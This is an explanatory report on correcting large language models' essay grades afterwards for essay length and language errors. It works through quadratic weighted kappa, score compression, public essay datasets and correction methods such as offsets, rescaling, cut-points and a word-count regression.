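# Correcting language-model essay grades for length and language errors: whether it works and what it risks

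## What does it mean to correct a language model's essay grade afterwards?

Automated essay scoring uses software to give student writing roughly the score that a trained human rater would give it. In 1966, Project Essay Grade predicted raters' scores from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation (Li, Chen and colleagues, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, 2025). Its successors measured more features of the language, but developers still had to train them on essays that people had already scored.

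Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many researchers have tried using large language models (LLMs) to grade essays. They give the model an essay and a rubric, which describes what each score requires, and ask it for a score. A model used this way is called an LLM grader. It needs no training on scored essays, but its scores often differ from those of human raters. Where the differences follow a pattern, one simple option is to leave the model unchanged and adjust its scores afterwards, using things a computer can count, such as the essay's words and spelling mistakes.

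### One essay, seven scores

An undergraduate learning English wrote fewer than 80 words on what makes a good hobby for college students. The essay recommends exercise because students eat badly and a healthy body may help them find a partner. Several of its sentences are ungrammatical. The rubric scores content, organisation and language from 1 to 5 each, for a total between 3 and 15. The human rater gave 1 on all three, the lowest possible total of 3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave 2, 2 and 1.5, a total of 5.5.

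*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) prints this essay with the model's written feedback, which lists thin reasons, abrupt transitions and grammatical errors. The model still scored the essay 2.5 points higher than the human score. The signed error is the model score minus the human score, so a positive value means the model was more lenient. Five other models gave totals between 4.5 and 7.5, so all six had positive signed errors.

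Models can also grade an essay lower than a human does. A human rater gave 12 out of 12 to a school student's story about waiting patiently for a new puppy, which had a few small errors. GPT-4.1 gave it 7 and GPT-5 mini gave it 9, though Llama 2, an older model from Meta, also gave it 12. Across their data, Mathew and colleagues found that the models tended to overrate short, thin essays and underrate longer ones with minor errors.

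Both examples use trait scoring, also called analytic scoring, in which the rater scores several qualities separately. In holistic scoring, the rater gives one score for the whole essay. Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of LLM grading and counted 37 with analytic rubrics and 26 with holistic ones. If language has its own score, a correction for spelling can change that score and leave the content score alone. With a holistic score, nobody can see how much the model took off for spelling.

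### The proposal, and what else a school could do

This report examines a suggestion that Mathew and colleagues made in March 2026, in one sentence of their paper's discussion section. They wrote that "simple post-processing heuristics could potentially adjust scores" to account for factors such as essay length or minor language errors. They did not propose a specific rule or test one.

A post-processing correction is a rule that somebody applies to a score after the model has given it. For example, a school might subtract two points from the model's total whenever an essay has fewer than 100 words. The hobby essay would then drop from 5.5 to 3.5, half a point away from the human score. The model would not read the essay again, and its instructions would stay the same. But this invented rule would also take two points from an excellent answer of 90 words, and nothing so far justifies either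 number. To choose such numbers sensibly, the school needs a calibration set, a batch of essays that people have scored and from which it can estimate the correction.

A school could instead change the prompt, the instructions that the model receives before it grades. Mathew and colleagues added two example essays with their human scores. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Llama 3's agreement on the patience stories rose from 0.19 to 0.46, but Llama 4's agreement on the English learners' essays fell from 0.34 to 0.30. Longer instructions have also had mixed results. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared a prompt that only named what to score with one that contained the full rubric. For Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric raised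 QWK from 0.533 to 0.601 on a holistic task but lowered it from 0.321 to 0.235 on a task with six traits.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on human-scored essays. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) cites a case in which light fine-tuning on 480 essays brought an open model to a QWK of 0.70. Fine-tuning requires technical skill and a model whose owner permits further training. A post-processing correction works on any model that returns a number, and it keeps the original score, so a teacher can see what the rule did and undo it.

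### How QWK measures agreement

Nearly every claim about these corrections is a claim about QWK, so its workings are worth some arithmetic. Let $O_{ij}$ be the number of essays to which human raters gave score $i$ and the model gave score $j$. Let $E_{ij}$ be the number one would expect in that cell if the two sets of scores had nothing to do with each other, given how often each grader uses each score. Then

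$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Squaring the gap penalizes large misses disproportionately. The penalty is 1 for a miss by one point, 4 for a miss by two points, and 25 for giving a 1 where the human gave a 6. Some versions of the formula divide every penalty by the largest possible one, but the result is the same because the divisor cancels.

For numerical scores there is a simpler form. Apart from constants that cancel, the top of the fraction is the average squared gap between the model score $m$ and the human score $h$ on the same essay. The bottom is the average squared gap when one pairs every model score with every human score, regardless of which essay they belong to. Written out, the two are

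$$\text{top} = \text{var}(m) + \text{var}(h) - 2\,\text{cov}(m,h) + (\bar m - \bar h)^2,$$

$$\text{bottom} = \text{var}(m) + \text{var}(h) + (\bar m - \bar h)^2.$$

Variance (var) measures how widely scores spread around their mean, and covariance (cov) how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. Subtracting the fraction from 1 leaves

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(m,h)}{\text{var}(m) + \text{var}(h) + (\bar m - \bar h)^2}.$$

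*On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (Vaughn and Justice, 2015) derives an equivalent expression from the table of counts. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) uses sample variances, so its version multiplies the squared difference of means by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of essays. With a few hundred essays, this factor makes no practical difference.

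Different kinds of grading fault can affect the denominator, so a single QWK figure can mislead. The example below uses eight invented essays, graded on a six-point scale by three invented graders.

| Grader | Scores for the eight essays | Mean | Variance | Covariance with human scores | QWK | QWK after the best offset | QWK after matching mean and spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4 | 2 | | | | |
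| Harsh | 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compressed | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Noisy | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The harsh grader's QWK is 2 × 2 / (2 + 2 + 1), the compressed grader's is 2 × 1 / (0.5 + 2 + 0), and the noisy grader's is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2 + 0). All three come to 0.80.

The harsh grader scores every essay one point too low. An offset, a constant added to every score, can correct this, and here an offset of 1 gives perfect agreement. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating such an offset from a small set of human-scored essays. All five of their models scored lower on average than human raters on all three of their datasets.

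An offset doesn't help the compressed grader, because its average is already right. Its scores are crowded into the middle of the scale, which is called score compression, so strong essays score too low and weak ones too high. Adding a constant would make the strong essays' scores more accurate and the weak essays' scores less accurate, and subtracting one would do the reverse. Stretching the scores away from their mean until they spread as widely as the human scores does help. Rangel and Davalos point out that, among real models, a shifted grader and a compressed grader can reach similar QWK, but subtracting a constant corrects only the shifted one.

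The noisy grader is harder to correct. Its average is also right, but of the essays that human raters scored 4, it gave one a 2 and another a 6. It also gave a 2 to both essays that the raters scored 2. A rule that uses only the model's score cannot separate essays with the same score, so no relabelling of the scale gets this grader above 0.82.

That ceiling is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Correlation measures how closely the two sets follow a straight-line relationship, whatever their means and spreads. QWK reaches it only when the means and spreads match. In *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain what this means in practice for ETS, a large American testing organisation. The mean and spread of automated scores can be reset after scoring, but this doesn't change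 the correlation.

On one set of school essays, Mathew and colleagues measured a QWK of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.57 between Llama 3's scores and a human rater's. Shifting and stretching the model's scores could raise QWK to about 0.57 at most, because neither changes the correlation. A correction that also uses the essay's length or error count can raise the correlation itself, because it adds information that the model's score may lack and can give different grades to two essays that the model scored the same. This doesn't establish whether the human scores are worth matching that closely.

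### The essays behind the numbers

Most of the evidence comes from the same few public essay collections. The ASAP figures below come from Mathew and colleagues and cover the two tasks they used. The other figures come from Kucia and colleagues.

| Dataset | Writers and writing | Scoring | Essays | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | School students in grades 7–10; letters to a newspaper about computers (Task 1) and stories about patience (Task 7) | Task 1 holistic, 1–6; Task 7 four traits, total 0–12 | 1,783 and 1,569 | 410 and 192 |
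| ASAP 2.0 | US students in grades 6–10; arguments based on source texts | Holistic, 1–6 | 24,728 | 363 |
| ELLIPSE | Learners of English | Six traits, 1–5 in half points | 6,482 | 428 |
| DREsS | Learners of English as a foreign language; new undergraduate essays plus older collections rescaled to one rubric | Three traits, 1–5 in half points | 8,487 | 329 |

ASAP 2.0 is a separate collection from the original ASAP, so a result on one may not hold for the other. ELLIPSE mostly scores surface language. Five of its six traits, including grammar, vocabulary and conventions, are what Kucia and colleagues call lower-order concerns. Only cohesion is about how the whole text fits together.

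Two trained raters do not always agree on an essay's score, and their level of agreement is the natural standard for judging a model's. The two human raters reach a QWK of 0.72 on both ASAP tasks. For ASAP 2.0, Rangel and Davalos quote a published figure of 0.745. Some human scores look odd. One ASAP story meant to be about patience is a fragment of roughly 60 words about wanting to watch a film, and it never mentions patience. The human rater gave it a perfect 12, while GPT-5 mini gave it a 3. The transcript is full of question marks, so the rater may have seen a longer text than the model did.

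### The 0.70 convention

Testing programmes commonly treat a QWK or correlation of 0.70 with human scores as good enough for scoring real candidates. The figure comes from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. Casabianca and colleagues explain that at 0.70, the scoring model accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores (0.70 squared is 0.49) and the rest is error. Strictly, this calculation is valid for a correlation, and for QWK only when the two graders' scores have the same mean and spread, which is often not true when one grader is an LLM.

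Two other limits usually go with it. Agreement between machine and human should be less than 0.10 below agreement between two humans, and the average machine and human grades should differ by less than 0.15 of a standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the grades are.

By this standard, LLM graders vary widely, with QWK values from 0.00 to 0.97 among those Li and colleagues collected. On ASAP 2.0, Rangel and Davalos tested 18 open-weight models, the kind a school could run on its own computers, and the best reached 0.604 without any correction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, level with human raters, though on only 50 essays and with a 95% interval from 0.588 to 0.853. A correction can therefore help more at a school that must keep student writing on its own computers than at one that can send it to the strongest commercial models.

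The invented graders show what the convention can miss. All three are comfortably above the 0.70 threshold. The harsh grader fails the limit on averages because its average is about 0.7 of a standard deviation too low, even though adding one point to each of its scores would make it perfect. The compressed grader passes every test if the human raters agree with each other at a typical 0.72 or 0.745, but it never awards a 2 or a 6, the scores human raters gave to half of the essays.

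## How do model grades differ from human grades on long essays and on essays with errors?

A correction can only remove errors that follow a pattern, such as the leniency toward short essays and the harshness toward small mistakes that Mathew and colleagues described. Later experiments on school essays confirm the pattern for length, but any grader whose scores are noisy and fall in a narrow range would show much of the same pattern. There is less evidence on how models treat mistakes.

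### Six models and three sets of essays

Mathew and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 on the two ASAP tasks and on 1,917 of the newer undergraduate essays in DREsS. Each model received the essay task, the rubric, the score range and the essay, and had to return a score and then an explanation.

On ASAP, the highest QWK between a model and the first human rater was 0.30, compared with 0.72 between the two human raters. On DREsS, the highest was 0.34, but each essay has only one human score, so agreement between human raters can't be measured. Newer models did not reliably do better. Llama 4 agreed with the raters less than Llama 3 did on both ASAP tasks, but more on DREsS.

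The researchers then grouped the essays by human score and examined the signed errors, which were mostly positive for low-scoring essays, fell roughly linearly as the human score rose, and were negative at the top. Essay length rose with the human score in all three sets, while a standard readability formula changed much less. The researchers also read the essays on which model and human scores differed most. From all of this evidence, they concluded that models overrate short or underdeveloped essays.

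But grouping essays by human score makes this result almost unavoidable. Essays with very high human scores got them partly because they happened to please that rater, so any second grader will score them lower on average. The two ASAP raters show the same effect. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, reports that the first rater's scores for the letters about computers had a mean of 4.26 and a standard deviation of 0.84, while the second rater's had a mean of 4.27 and a standard deviation of 0.82. The correlation between them was 0.72. If the relationship is a straight line, letters that the first rater scored 6 would average about 5.5 from the second, and letters that the first scored 2 would average about 2.7. The second rater would look lenient toward weak letters and harsh toward strong ones, and so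 would the first if the two were swapped.

### Sorting the essays by length instead

Sorting essays by length is fairer because length does not depend on random error in a rater's score. Rangel and Davalos took a random sample of 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, divided them into fifths by length, and had 18 open-weight models grade them with the official rubric. In the shortest fifth (234 words or fewer), the median model scored essays 0.52 points above the human score. In the longest fifth (478 words or more), it scored them 0.78 points below. The signed error, meaning the model score minus the human score, fell with length for all 18 models.

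In the largest disagreements, the models again scored long essays too low and short essays too high. On each of 36 essays, at least two-thirds of the models missed the human score by two points or more. The 24 essays they scored too low had a median length of 674 words, and the 12 they scored too high had a median of 236, compared with 340 for the whole sample.

Much smaller models err in the same direction. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, tested four models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, using 1,199 essays from all eight ASAP tasks. They obtained scores in three ways: one overall score, an average of separate trait scores, and that average stretched to fill the scale. Signed error fell from the shortest quarter of essays to the longest in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and method. When the models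 gave one overall score, the drop was between 0.19 and 0.36 of the score range.

This pattern does not hold for language models in general. In *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for automated peer review, models tended to give longer manuscripts higher scores, a tendency human reviewers did not show.

### Do the models ignore length?

In two studies, essay length correlated less strongly with model scores than with human scores, a pattern Rangel and Davalos call length insensitivity. In their sample, length had a correlation of 0.73 with human scores and a median correlation of 0.42 with model scores. Kucia and colleagues found a similar gap on ASAP 2.0, where the correlation was 0.71 for human scores and 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B scores. They suggest that the model follows the rubric's content criteria more strictly and is less prone to confusing length with quality than human graders are.

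There is a duller possibility. Suppose that a model's score $m$ is only a compressed and noisy copy of the human score $h$:

$$m = a + b\,h + e.$$

Here $a$ is a constant, $b$ is a number between 0 and 1 that compresses the scale, and $e$ is noise unrelated to the human score or to the essay's length $L$. Such a grader has no attitude to length at all. Because the noise is unrelated to length, $\text{cov}(m,L) = b\,\text{cov}(h,L)$. Dividing by the standard deviations, written $\sigma$, turns covariances into correlations:

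$$\text{corr}(m,L) = \frac{b\,\sigma_h}{\sigma_m}\,\text{corr}(h,L).$$

The same steps with $h$ in place of $L$ show that the fraction is just $\text{corr}(m,h)$. So

$$\text{corr}(m,L) = \text{corr}(m,h) \times \text{corr}(h,L).$$

The median correlation between model and human scores in Rangel and Davalos's sample was 0.53. A noisy copy of the human scores would therefore have a correlation with length of about 0.53 × 0.73 = 0.39, close to the observed 0.42. Neither the constant nor the compression affects these correlations.

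The same calculation works for other experiments. Kundu and Barbosa graded the two ASAP tasks with Llama 2 and with GPT-3.5, which they call ChatGPT, and reported every correlation required. Kucia and colleagues reported their model's agreement, spread and average error, from which one can calculate its correlation with human scores by rearranging the QWK formula. The ranges in the table cover the separate traits, and the ASAP rows use the first human rater.

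| Essays and grader | Human score with length | Model score with human score | Noisy copy's score with length | Model score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, median of 18 models | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| ASAP 2.0, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| ASAP letters, Llama 2 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| ASAP letters, GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| ASAP stories, Llama 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
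| ASAP stories, GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DREsS, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.42–0.56 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.44–0.59 | 0.08–0.11 | 0.33 |

In seven of the eight rows, all but GPT-3.5 on the stories, the model's scores correlated with length at least as strongly as a noisy copy of the raters' scores would. Llama 2's correlation was much stronger than the calculation predicts, so at least one model's scores depended on length, or on something that goes with it, beyond what their agreement with the raters explains.

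The figures for the 18 models are approximate because they are medians, and the median of a product need not equal the product of two medians. The derivation is also for ordinary correlations, but Rangel and Davalos used rank correlations, which compare the order of essays rather than their scores.

Noise in the human scores matters more. The calculation assumes that the model reproduces the published human score, including the part that depends on which rater happened to read the essay. If the model's grade instead reflects only the judgment that raters share, the prediction must be divided by the reliability of the human scores, which is the expected correlation between two independent human scorings. With the published agreement of 0.745 as the reliability, the prediction rises from 0.39 to 0.52. If each published score is an average of two raters, the reliability is about 0.85 and the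 prediction is 0.45. The observed 0.42 is below both adjusted predictions but above the unadjusted 0.39, so on ASAP 2.0 the models may underweight length somewhat or not at all. The same adjustment does not account for Llama 2's excess or for the results on the two learner datasets.

### Essays by learners of English

On DREsS and ELLIPSE, the human scores depended much less on length. Kucia and colleagues found that on DREsS, scores from Llama 3.1 70B correlated with length about as strongly as the human scores did, at 0.39 and 0.37. On ELLIPSE, the correlation was 0.33 for the model and 0.18 for the human raters.

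Across the three datasets, the correlation between score and essay length ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 for human raters but only from 0.33 to 0.47 for Llama, so the datasets differ mostly in how the humans scored. On the two learner datasets, DREsS and ELLIPSE, Llama's scores were spread about 0.8 times as widely as the human scores. Together with the correlations, this implies that Llama's signed error (its score minus the human score) falls only slightly with length on DREsS and rises slightly on ELLIPSE. A rule that adds points to long essays would help on ASAP 2.0 but would push Llama's grades on ELLIPSE in the wrong direction.

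This seems to conflict with Mathew and colleagues' claim that models overrate short essays on DREsS too. The two studies used different models, and most of Kucia and colleagues' DREsS essays come from the older collections. But Mathew and colleagues grouped their essays by human score, which would make models appear to overrate short essays even if length had no effect.

### Why compression makes long essays look underrated

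Subtracting the human score from the noisy copy gives its signed error:

$$m - h = a + (b-1)\,h + e.$$

Because $b$ is below 1, the signed error falls as the human score rises. Longer essays get higher human scores on average, so the signed error also falls with length, even though the formula doesn't include length.

Rangel and Davalos's numbers can be used to estimate how large this effect could be. The mean human score rose from 1.88 in the shortest fifth of essays to 4.07 in the longest, and the median model's scores were spread 0.62 times as widely as the human scores. If the model's scores were a compressed copy of the human scores with no noise, $b$ would be 0.62. Noise takes up part of the spread, so for a noisy copy $b$ would be 0.53 × 0.62, or about 0.33.

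| Grader | Rise in mean score, shortest to longest fifth | Change in signed error |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 2.19 | |
| Compressed copy without noise | 1.36 | −0.83 |
| Compressed and noisy copy | 0.72 | −1.47 |
| Median of the 18 models | 0.89 | −1.30 |

Compression alone could account for a drop of 0.83 points, nearly two-thirds of the drop Rangel and Davalos observed. With noise added, the predicted drop is slightly larger than the observed one.

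The models' scores are certainly compressed into a narrower range than the human scores. 97% of the models' scores were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. Essays that human raters scored 6 averaged 4.00 from the models, and essays they scored 1 averaged 2.15. These two averages exaggerate the compression because they group essays by human score, but the difference between 97% and 85% does not depend on grouping.

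If compression causes much of the slope, stretching the scores should flatten it, and Nguyen and colleagues' results fit this. When one of their models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave a single overall score, its signed error fell by 0.29 of the score range from the shortest quarter of essays to the longest. When it scored traits separately and those scores were stretched to fill the scale, the drop was 0.05. The stretching used no information about length, though scoring traits separately may also have helped.

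Rangel and Davalos compared seven essay tasks within ASAP 2.0. Agreement between model and human scores was highest for essays on car-free cities (median QWK 0.58) and lowest for essays on driverless cars (0.38). Essay length correlated with human scores at 0.60 and model scores at 0.52 on the car-free cities task, and at 0.77 and 0.37 on the driverless cars task. Across the seven tasks, agreement tended to be lower where the gap between these two correlations was wider (rank correlation −0.86). Rangel and Davalos conclude that length explains much of the variation in agreement. Noise in the model's scores could also explain the pattern, because it would lower all their correlations, including the one with length, and so widen the gap. Seven tasks are too few to show which explanation is right.

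Length can still help correct model grades. Among essays with the same median model score, length correlated at about 0.64 with the human score. When a grader is noisy, anything else that correlates with human scores helps predict them. A correction for length could therefore raise agreement with human scores even if the models already weighted length exactly as human raters do.

### Essays with errors

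Mathew and colleagues ran LanguageTool, an open-source grammar and spelling checker, on the essays that human raters had given the maximum score. It flagged at least one error in every essay, most often in spelling. The models frequently mentioned such errors in their feedback and scored these essays lower than the raters did. The researchers suggest that raters tolerate small errors when an essay is well developed, but they call this a hypothesis that cannot be tested with today's datasets. A checker will find something in most school writing, so errors in top essays are weak evidence of how much the raters or the models deducted for them.

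GPT-4.1 gave the story about the new puppy 7 points, while the human rater gave it 12. Of the five points that GPT-4.1 took off, two were for conventions, the trait that covers spelling and punctuation, and the rest were for ideas, organisation and style. Full marks for conventions would have raised its total only to 9.

Some of the models' harshness on ASAP may also be a penalty for anonymisation. To protect privacy, the dataset's publishers replaced names and some ordinary capitalised words with codes. In the puppy story, a code replaces part of the word "can't". The human raters presumably read the original text. In its feedback on the story about wanting to watch a film, GPT-5 mini treated the codes as mistakes and advised the student to remove them. DREsS has no such codes.

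Kundu and Barbosa counted errors in the ASAP essays. Among the letters about computers, those with more spelling errors tended to get slightly higher scores from the two human raters (correlations of 0.11 and 0.13) and slightly lower scores from GPT-3.5 (−0.15). Llama 2's scores were almost unrelated to the number of spelling errors (0.02). For the stories, the correlations were about 0.2 for both human raters, −0.21 for GPT-3.5 and 0.08 for Llama 2.

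Kundu and Barbosa suggest that human raters may often overlook errors. A simpler explanation is that long essays contain more errors because they contain more words. Their analysis used total error counts rather than errors per hundred words, and human scores rise steeply with length. The correlation between error counts and human scores could therefore be positive even if the raters took something off for every mistake.

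GPT-3.5's negative correlations are more informative, because noise and compression can shrink a correlation toward zero but cannot reverse its sign. On the letters, a noisy copy of the first rater's scores would have a correlation of about +0.03 with spelling errors, whereas GPT-3.5's scores had one of −0.15. GPT-3.5 therefore penalised errors, or something that goes with them, in a way the raters did not. For Llama 2, the difference is too small to mean much.

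The penalty for misspellings in the letters was modest. Kundu and Barbosa found that letters averaged a score of 1.78 when GPT-3.5's explanation mentioned "several" or "numerous" misspellings, or used a similar word, and 1.91 when it did not mention spelling. The first group averaged 13.5 misspelled words and the second 8.2. The gap was wider on the stories, which were scored from 0 to 15 (1.39 against 2.32), but badly spelled stories may also be worse in other ways.

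Models also differ in what their scores seem to depend on. Mathew and colleagues counted the praise and criticism of each trait in the models' feedback on the stories, and trained a second program to predict each model's score from those counts. For GPT-3.5, criticism of conventions had the most influence on the predicted score. For GPT-4.1, praise of ideas had almost four times as much influence as criticism of conventions. For GPT-5 mini, criticism of style had about twice as much influence as criticism of conventions. This suggests that surface errors matter less to the overall scores of the newer GPT models, although Kucia and colleagues found Llama 3.1 70B harsh when it scored grammar as a separate trait. The evidence from Mathew and colleagues is uncertain because their prompt asked for the score before the feedback, so a model may have listed errors to justify a low score that it gave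 for other reasons.

A better test is to add errors to a text and score both versions. Walsh and Ivan (2026) did this in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, using a scoring system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 series and 545 short answers to questions about situations such as a disagreement in a group project. When they randomly altered 5% of the characters, the average score fell from 3.11 to 3.06 on a five-point scale. With 30% altered, which left the text barely legible, the average was still 2.98. It fell sharply only when at least 40% were altered.

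Walsh and Ivan designed the system to reward skills such as collaboration and to disregard spelling. Their result shows that current models can disregard errors when spelling is not part of what they score. But essay rubrics usually include spelling, and the answers averaged only 54 words. Neither Mathew and colleagues nor Kundu and Barbosa altered essays in this way, so their results cannot separate the penalty for an error from the penalty for other weaknesses in the same essay.

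## How is a correction built from length and a few human scores?

Corrections range from a single added constant to a statistical model with dozens of coefficients. More complex corrections can fix more kinds of error. But most of them have to be estimated from the calibration set of human-scored essays, and a school may have only a few dozen of these.

### Shifting and stretching the scores

The simplest rule is an offset. A teacher scores some essays, subtracts the model's average on those essays from the human average, and adds the difference to every later model score. Even this one number is uncertain. If the gap between human and model scores varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of one point, a teacher who scores 25 essays can estimate the average gap only to within about 0.4 points.

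Rounding can then undo the whole correction. When Rangel and Davalos tested the 18 open-weight models on ASAP 2.0, the models' average signed errors ranged from −0.49 to +0.28. Correcting for an average error this small shifts each whole-number score by less than half a point, so rounding restores the original score. If final grades must be whole numbers, an offset would not change any of the 18 models' grades.

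Kimi-K2.6's average error was only −0.01, so an offset would barely change its scores, but they were as compressed as the other models'.

Min-max rescaling stretches the scores instead. It gives the lowest model score in a batch the bottom grade, gives the highest the top grade, and spaces the rest proportionally. For a model score $m$ and a scale from $a$ to $b$, the new score is

$$a + (b-a)\,\frac{m - m_{\min}}{m_{\max} - m_{\min}}.$$

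This rule needs no human scores. Lee, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring*, had models score four traits from 0 to 10 in separate conversations, averaged the four, and stretched the averages. Before stretching, they limited outliers so that one extreme score could not set the end of the scale for every essay. If an average was more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) beyond the quartiles, they moved it to that limit.

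On ASAP, stretching raised Llama 2 7B's agreement with human raters from a QWK of 0.254 to 0.477, and pulling in outliers as well raised it to 0.484. On TOEFL11, a collection of essays by non-native speakers taking an English test, stretching alone lowered Llama 2 13B's QWK from 0.445 to 0.420, but stretching and pulling in outliers together raised it to 0.567.

Stretching scores within a batch makes a student's grade depend on who else is in it, so the best essay in a weak class would still get a top grade. Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking the minimum and maximum from 30 other essays on the same task and keeping them fixed. Their harshest model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave nearly all its trait scores between 2 and 4 out of 10. Stretching within the batch raised its QWK from 0.204 to 0.388, and using the fixed values preserved most of the gain (0.361). The 30 essays have to range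 from weak to strong, or the ends of the scale will be in the wrong place. SmolLM2, which already used the whole trait scale, got slightly worse with batch stretching (0.345 to 0.331), so it is worth checking a model's score distribution before stretching its scores.

The rule suits averages of several traits, which take many different values, better than single whole-number scores, where stretching and rounding can leave some scores unused. For example, a grader on ASAP 2.0 might have no average error and the median model's spread, 0.62 times that of the human scores. The human scores in Rangel and Davalos's sample averaged 2.94, so matching the spreads means moving every score 1.61 times as far from 2.94. A 2 becomes 1.42, a 3 becomes 3.04 and a 4 becomes 4.65, which round to 1, 3 and 5. No essay then gets a 2 or a 4, although human raters gave those scores to 48% of the essays.

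### Cut-points

Cut-points are boundaries that turn a continuous value into a whole-number score. A six-point scale needs five of them, $c_1 < c_2 < \dots < c_5$, and an essay's final score is 1 plus the number of cut-points its value exceeds.

Rangel and Davalos first placed their cut-points so that the share of calibration essays in each band matched the share of human scores at that level. For example, if human raters gave 8% of the calibration essays a 1, the lowest 8% of values fell below $c_1$. Rangel and Davalos then moved the cut-points one at a time to the positions that gave the highest QWK on the calibration set.

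Cut-points can correct any distortion that keeps the essays in the right order. This includes an offset, a compressed scale, and a scale with uneven steps, such as when a grader is strict about awarding a 5 but generous with a 3. Cut-points can't reorder essays or separate essays with the same value.

That last limit matters for LLM graders. If a model only gives 2, 3 or 4, cut-points can't sort the essays into more than three groups. Moving a boundary from 2.1 to 2.9 changes no grades, because no scores fall between them. Averaging the scores of three models helps somewhat, because the averages come in thirds of a point and can take 16 values between 1 and 6. With the single best model, cut-points lowered agreement on new essays until the calibration set reached 400.

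Rare scores are also a problem. Only 10 of the 1,000 essays in the sample had a human score of 6. A random calibration set of 100 essays has about a 35% chance of containing none of them, and a set of 25 has about a 78% chance. A set without any gives no evidence of where the boundary between 5 and 6 should be. A teacher could deliberately include some very strong and very weak essays in the set, but would then have to adjust the first step above, because the share of essays at each score would no longer match the class.

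### Adding the word count

None of these rules uses anything except the model's score. Rangel and Davalos added the word count $w$ by computing a new value for each essay,

$$s = b_0 + b_1\,m + b_2 \ln w,$$

where $m$ is the average score from the three models that agreed best with humans on the calibration set. They chose the three coefficients by least squares, which makes the average squared gap between $s$ and the human score as small as possible. Cut-points then turned $s$ into a grade. The whole correction has eight numbers, three coefficients and five cut-points.

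For one calibration set of 100 essays, they published the result:

$$s = -6.91 + 0.57\,m + 1.39 \ln w,$$

with cut-points at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. The logarithm makes equal percentage increases in length worth the same amount. Going from 200 to 400 words adds 0.96 to $s$, and so does going from 400 to 800. An extra point from all three models adds 0.57. In this fit, doubling an essay's length therefore counts for about as much as 1.7 points of the models' judgment.

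Suppose all three models give an essay a 3. Then $s = -5.20 + 1.39 \ln w$, and one can solve for the length at which the essay crosses each cut-point. For the boundary between 2 and 3,

$$\ln w = \frac{2.52 + 5.20}{1.39} = 5.55, \qquad w \approx 258.$$

By the same calculation, the boundary between 3 and 4 falls at about 497 words and the one between 4 and 5 at about 793. The table gives all the boundaries for the three scores that models use most.

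| Final grade | Words needed if the models give 2 | Words needed if the models give 3 | Words needed if the models give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 237 | under 157 | under 104 |
| 2 | 237 | 157 | 104 |
| 3 | 389 | 258 | 171 |
| 4 | 749 | 497 | 330 |
| 5 | 1,196 | 793 | 526 |
| 6 | 2,368 | 1,571 | 1,043 |

Near the middle of the scale, the correction penalizes short essays and rewards long ones. It leaves grades of 2, 3 and 4 unchanged at the sample's median length of 340 words, lowers each by one point at 200 words, and raises each by one point at 550 words.

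In an example from Rangel and Davalos, all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3. The published coefficients give $s = -6.91 + 1.71 + 8.91 = 3.71$, which differs from the paper's 3.68 because the printed coefficients are rounded. Both values fall between the third and fourth cut-points, so the final grade is 4, halfway between the models' score and the human score of 5. Because of the rounding, each word count in the table could also be off by a few per cent.

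The fitted cut-points that turn $s$ into whole numbers are closer together than the boundaries simple rounding would use (1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5), so more essays end up at the extremes. An essay that the models scored 3 needs 793 words to get a 5 with the fitted cut-points, but would need about 1,073 with rounding.

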